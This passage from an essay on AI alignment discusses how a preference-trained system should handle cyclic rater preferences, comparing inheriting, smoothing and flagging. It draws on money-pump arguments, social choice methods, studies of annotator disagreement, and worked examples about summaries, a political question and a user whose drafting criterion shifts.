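Even if a preference model can represent a cycle, someone must still decide whether the trained system should act on it. If the cycle in the four-response example remains after repetition and splitting, the developer can let the system inherit it, smooth it into a consistent order, or flag it for someone else to decide.

### Three policies

| Policy | What the system keeps | What users get in the four-response example |
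|---|---|---|
| Inherit | The win rate of every pair | A 38% of the time, B 23% and C 38% |
| Smooth | One order, such as A, B, C, D | A, or mostly A |
| Flag | A partial order, with A, B and C above D, and a record of the conflict | A question, several of the three answers, or a reply from a person |

When comparing two responses, a system can reproduce a cycle exactly. When answering a prompt, it has to pick one response, and the closest it can come to inheriting the cycle is to use the maximal lottery from the previous section. Any method that ends in a single score for each response smooths the cycle. Flagging requires both a record of the cycle and an action based on it, because without the action the user still gets the smoothed answer. The record should include the votes on each pair, the raters' groups and the results of any repeated comparisons.

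Whether to inherit, smooth or flag a cycle matters only when the cycle is among the best responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. The maximal lottery always picks the fourth response, which also has the highest Bradley-Terry score if raters compared every pair equally often. The first step is therefore to check whether one response beats all the others. Such a response becomes unlikely when there are many responses and few raters. In Liu and colleagues' model of random rankings, the chance that one exists with three raters falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

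### The money-pump argument for smoothing

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that someone who has them can be led to pay for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works even if she knows every offer in advance. Suppose she has A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and receives up to three offers:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A. If she accepts, the offers end.
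2. Swap A for B. If she accepts, the offers end.
3. Swap A for C.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she still prefers A, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

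The conclusion that her preferences are irrational rests on six premises:

1. If she prefers one thing to another, she would give up some small amount to get it.
2. She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least while she has made no irrational choice.
3. Only the options still ahead of her bear on what it is rational to choose.
4. Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational.
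5. The sequence of offers is possible.
6. If preferences force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson defends the first premise against the objection that some preferences are too slight to pay for. He argues that any strict preference has some margin, and the fee can be set below it.

The second premise addresses an older objection, that someone who looks ahead would avoid the pump. In the traditional version, she swaps A for C, C for B, and then pays to swap B for A, so with foresight she would stop at C. Sobel (2001) agrees in *Money Pumps* that foresight defeats this pump. Rabinowicz describes one in *Money Pump with Foresight* that foresight cannot stop, because the exploiter persists. But in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) object that the reasoning behind that pump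 assumes she would still trust her own rationality after choosing irrationally. The three offers above avoid this problem, because the rational choice for someone who looks ahead always ends the sequence.

The third premise is easier to doubt. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, asks why a person should ignore her earlier choices. She could resolve to keep A and refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that when the third offer comes, she still prefers C to A, so keeping A means choosing against her own preference. If she changes her preferences to match the plan, she no longer has the cycle. If she refuses because she dislikes being exploited, she is letting an opportunity she can no longer recover influence her choice.

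*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on a related defense of incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs unranked. An agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The same rule protects her from the three offers. After refusing B, she cannot accept C, because she prefers B to C. She would therefore keep A at the third offer, and knowing this, she refuses the first two. If her preferences were incomplete but transitive, the rule would only decide between options she has not ranked. With the cycle, it makes her keep A although she prefers C, so the defense of incomplete preferences doesn't carry over to cyclic ones.

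Critics of the fourth premise describe an endless series of offers in which a person with ordinary preferences gains a little each time she accepts, but loses everything and pays a fee if she accepts them all. If she were required to accept each offer, sensible preferences would count as irrational. Gustafsson replies that she cannot be required to accept each one, because someone who foresaw accepting every offer would refuse the first.

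The fifth premise can fail if describing the options more fully removes the cycle. In Gustafsson's example, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. "Staying at home" then stands for two outcomes. Gustafsson accepts finer descriptions only where it is rational to care about the difference, since otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency.

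As for the sixth premise, a person may never meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson says this is irrelevant to whether the person's preferences are rational, and that the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. But a developer mostly wants to know about the effects.

### Does it apply to a population or a chatbot?

The same three offers can also lead a group that decides by majority vote to pay a needless fee. Suppose the three equal groups in a Condorcet cycle vote on each offer, and everyone looks ahead. Working back from the last offer, two thirds prefer C to A at the third, two thirds prefer B to C at the second, and two thirds prefer A with a small fee to B at the first. The voters therefore pay the fee, although all of them would rather have A without it. Each voter has a transitive ranking, so the problem comes from deciding one offer at a time by majority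 vote. Choosing once among the final results would avoid it. The maximal lottery over A, B, C and A with the fee gives zero probability to A with the fee.

A chatbot that answers one prompt faces no sequence of offers and has nothing to pay with. The money pump applies better to an agent that keeps revising its work. If the agent has written A, and a judge with the example's win rates compares A with C, then C with B, then B with A, the judge accepts all three changes 57% of the time, and the agent is back at A after three rounds of work. Keeping a list of rejected versions, and stopping when one comes up again, would prevent this without changing any preferences.

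Someone with cyclic preferences can also lose money. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* describes a hypothetical assistant that learns a gambling addict's preferences and finds a cycle that makes him lose predictably at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money. This is the best case for smoothing, because the same person has the cycle, faces repeated choices and loses the money.

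Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems often need only local coherence. People are usually willing to trade off their values within one task, even if they would not do so across their whole lives. A system can therefore rank the responses to a single prompt consistently without applying a single scale of value to everything it does.

### Consistency does not pick the order

Even where the money-pump argument succeeds, it supports having some acyclic order without saying which. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Different methods give these results:

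| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count, or Bradley-Terry on all the votes | C, B, A |
| Delete the narrowest majority | B, C, A |
| Instant runoff (eliminate the option with the fewest first places) | A, B, C |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

The three orders in the table come from Conitzer and colleagues, and the tie and the lottery follow from the same votes. Each option comes first in one of the orders. Training on every vote favors C, while deleting the weakest arrow before training favors B. People who use either method may regard the choice between them as a technical matter of data cleaning.

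Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual choice, the Borda count, rewards a response that is broadly acceptable against many others, even if another has stronger support in a direct comparison. This can be a good way to find a compromise, but critics object that it also favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A developer could reasonably prefer either kind of response, but should know which one the training method favors.

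Conitzer and colleagues question correcting raters' inconsistent answers. Correction assumes each person has "true" values behind those answers. If those values don't exist, correction may remove information, and someone could use it to remove inconvenient feedback on purpose.

### Cycles that may not be mistakes

Some philosophers think a person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Sobel argues that some cyclic preferences can be reasonable, and Rabinowicz distinguishes vicious cycles from benign ones. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and argue that "better than" itself is not transitive.

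Temkin and Rachels's main argument against transitivity uses a series of pains. A year of agony is bad, but a hundred years of very slightly milder agony seem worse. A still longer period of slightly milder pain seems worse again, and after enough steps the series reaches a mild ache that lasts for an immense time. If each step makes things worse and "worse" is transitive, the ache must be worse than the year of agony. Temkin and Rachels find this unbelievable, so they reject transitivity. On Temkin's account, different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a lot between pains of similar intensity, but little between agony and an ache.

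Critics reply that one of the steps must be false even if nobody can say which, just as removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap though nobody can say which grain made the difference. They also doubt that anyone's intuitions about immense periods of time are reliable. The dispute is unresolved, and it applies to comparisons of answers too, because raters who follow Tversky's rule also let different considerations decide different comparisons. Temkin's view implies that they can sometimes be right to do so.

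Even so, a system shouldn't necessarily inherit the cycle. If A really is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, each of the three answers is worse than one of the others. The theory gives a reason not to treat the rater's judgments as errors, but it doesn't determine which answer the system should give.

The case for keeping a majority cycle in the data is stronger than the case for keeping a single rater's cycle, because a majority cycle can arise even when every rater's own ranking is transitive.

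### Should the answer be random?

In their survey, Halpern and colleagues present the maximal lottery as a way to avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily. The lottery spreads probability over the competing responses, so the disagreement remains visible in the system's behavior. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one answer leaves out relevant considerations.

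The lottery also limits how much benefit can be lost. Suppose each rater's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of choosing one response over another are η times the difference in benefit. With η = 10, a difference of 0.2 gives log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of picking the better response. Distortion is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the chosen policy's average benefit, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. According to a theorem in the survey, the lottery's distortion is at most about η/2 when η is large. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower distortion. Always choosing the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score can have a distortion of about η or more.

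This is a sound reason to prefer the lottery if the developer fears the worst case and can't collect better data, but it is little evidence of how well the lottery works on typical prompts. The lottery is also less representative than it sounds. Among the 23 voters, nine (39%) rank B first, but the lottery chooses B 64% of the time. Six (26%) rank C first, but it chooses C only 9% of the time. If one response beats each of the others with 51% of the votes, the lottery always chooses it, even though 49% voted against it in each comparison. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities, but adding near-copies can, however close they are.

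Randomizing answers makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them. Two people who ask the same question about a benefit claim may get different advice, and neither knows that chance decided it. An auditor would need many samples to establish what the system does. The developer can help the auditor by publishing the probabilities and logging each draw, but the problem for users remains because each person receives only one answer. In the three-group cycle, suppose a user loses 0 if she gets her first choice, 1 if she gets her second and 2 if she gets her third. Always answering A then gives an average loss of 1, and so does any lottery over A, B and C. Randomizing spreads the loss differently, but reducing it requires finding out what the user wants or adding a better answer.

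For a request for a poem or a list of names, variety is welcome in itself and these objections hardly matter.

### The case for flagging

Flagging addresses both problems because it does not hide one person's choice of method inside a score and can give the user something better than a draw.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation rule an explicit step in training, so that others can inspect it and argue about it. They also consider rules that select several responses, which the system would combine into one reply listing typical answers. In Tan and colleagues' model of human decisions, a person first evaluates the options on each value, then combines the evaluations where they are willing to, and then decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked. A system with the same structure could record that A, B and C rank above D without ranking A, B and C against each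 other, instead of acting on a preference that nobody has formed.

Tan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are the right target. They would have the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for an AI system's role, such as that of a good assistant, and then align the system with those standards. On this view, a cycle among three answers is a reason to ask what standard the answers should meet. One answer might fail that standard no matter how many raters liked it. People can disagree about standards too, and three proposed standards could also form a Condorcet cycle. But people would at least debate a few standards openly instead of leaving thousands of separate conflicts to a loss function.

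### Can models tell when raters disagree?

Automatic flagging requires a model that can recognize a conflict on a new prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties and slight preferences. Length was the most common cause, and over 75% of the disagreements involved matters of taste or unclear prompts rather than only errors.

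On MultiPref, a language-model judge declared a winner about as often when annotators were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Zhang and colleagues also measured how often reward models ranked a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a pair with high agreement, where guessing gives 50%. Models that output a single score did so 40% to 49% of the time, while models that predict a distribution of scores reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2.

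65% is too low for routine flagging, although Zhang and colleagues call these models effective. If the model's divisiveness scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the divisive pairs also flags about 30% of the others. With 15% of pairs seriously divisive, as in HelpSteer2, about three quarters of the flags would be false.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement? (2025)* finds that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers are significantly worse at predicting disagreement when human judgments vary a lot. A plausible reason is that this training rewards finding the one correct answer.

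Disagreement on a pair is also different from a cycle. Raters can split evenly on A and B without any cycle, and they can largely agree on pairs within one, as in the four-response example, where the loop contains two majorities of 88%. To detect a cycle, a system would have to compare several candidate answers with one another. Comparing every pair of four candidates in both orders takes 12 comparisons, which is reasonable for important prompts but wasteful for most.

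Flagging requires the system to ask for clarification, and training can remove that behavior. Zhang and colleagues had a judge score replies to unclear prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In a small sample from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, the clarifying reply lost in five of six cases. A system trained with a reward model fitted to such judgments would learn not to ask. The developer would need to reward good questions separately or set a fixed rule for when the system should ask.

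### What flagging costs

Every question delays the answer, and a user who gets too many will stop reading them. Three answers take longer to read than one. Passing a case to a person can take hours, and the reviewer may have no better grounds for deciding than the raters had.

Flagging every loop would waste most of this effort. Suppose a judge's single verdicts produce 1,000 loops, and fresh judges compare the same pairs twice more. If all the loops were Bradley-Terry noise, at most about 16 would recur in the same direction both times. A loop as strong as the one in the four-response example would do so 32% of the time. Two repetitions therefore remove nearly all the noise but miss most real cycles, so prompts with serious consequences should get several votes per pair instead.

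Flagging also creates an incentive to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes. If enough insincere votes can make a clear majority look like a conflict, an organized group could cast them to make the system hedge on a question that is not really in dispute.

### A slip between near-equal summaries

Suppose a judge compares three summaries of the same article and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The summaries contain the same facts, and the loop disappears when the judge sees each pair again in both orders. Smoothing is the right policy here. If the true scores of the best and worst summaries differ by 0.1, raters would prefer the best one only 52% of the time, so choosing the wrong one does almost no harm.

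When three summaries are nearly equal in quality, inheriting a cycle among them would not harm the reader, but it would teach a preference model a pattern that does not exist. Asking the reader to choose among them would waste her time. The developer can still count such cycles to monitor the judge. If one of the summaries gives the wrong dose of a drug, however, they are not nearly equal, and the cycle shows that the judge missed something important.

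### Rater groups split over a political answer

A user asks whether her city should charge drivers to enter the center. Answer A argues for the charge, B argues against it, and C argues for better buses instead. Three equal groups of raters rank these answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

Smoothing would give every user the same one-sided answer, and the ranking could depend on which pair raters happened to compare most often. Inheriting would give each user one of three one-sided answers at random. Asking a user for her political views and then agreeing with them would satisfy her, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

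A fourth answer, E, which sets out all three positions fairly, may resolve the conflict. If each group ranks its own favorite first and E second, E beats each of A, B and C with two thirds of the vote, although it is nobody's first choice. The maximal lottery then always picks E, and Bradley-Terry with equal comparison counts ranks it first, so the cycle among A, B and C no longer affects which answer is chosen.

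This works only if E is good enough to be everyone's second choice. A vague answer that offends nobody could win the same way. The developer should therefore decide what a fair answer to a political question must contain, publish that standard, and apply it to all such questions instead of reviewing each prompt separately.

### One user whose criterion shifts

A user compares three drafts of a project update. She prefers A to B because A is shorter, and B to C for the same reason. Then she remembers that her manager wants the figures, so she prefers C, the longest, to A.

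An assistant that followed each verdict could cycle through the drafts indefinitely. One that smoothed the cycle would probably settle on A, since two of her three choices favored brevity, and her manager would not get the figures. The assistant could instead ask, "Is this for your team or your manager?" Answering takes her a few seconds and also settles every later draft. If the update is for both, the assistant can write a short version with the figures attached.

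This case is the closest of the three to the situation in the money-pump argument, because one person makes repeated choices. But Gustafsson's point about describing outcomes fully also applies. "A for the team" and "A for the manager" are different outcomes, and a person can rationally care about the difference. Once the assistant separates them, the cycle disappears.

The gambler's cycle is harder to handle. If he confirms each preference and the cycle remains, missing context doesn't explain it. The assistant could show him the cycle and what it has cost him, and let him decide which preference to give up. Correcting it silently might save him money, but it would replace his judgment with the assistant's.

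### Cause and stakes

The three cases call for different policies because both the causes and the consequences differ:

| Cause of the cycle | Little depends on the answer | A lot depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slips between near-equal responses | Smooth | Collect more judgments, then smooth |
| Raters with different values | Smooth, or inherit where variety is welcome | Flag, and set a public standard |
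| A context or criterion that shifts | Assume the likeliest one and say so | Ask the user |
| One person's stable cycle | Let her pick | Show her the loop before acting |
| Unknown | Smooth and keep a record | Pass it to a person |

The comparisons can help identify the cause of a cycle, but they cannot measure the stakes. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the votes alone would make omitting the grant look like an easy choice, although a minority of users badly needed the information. The developer has to judge the stakes from the subject, what the user is likely to do with the answer, and whether the user could undo the result.
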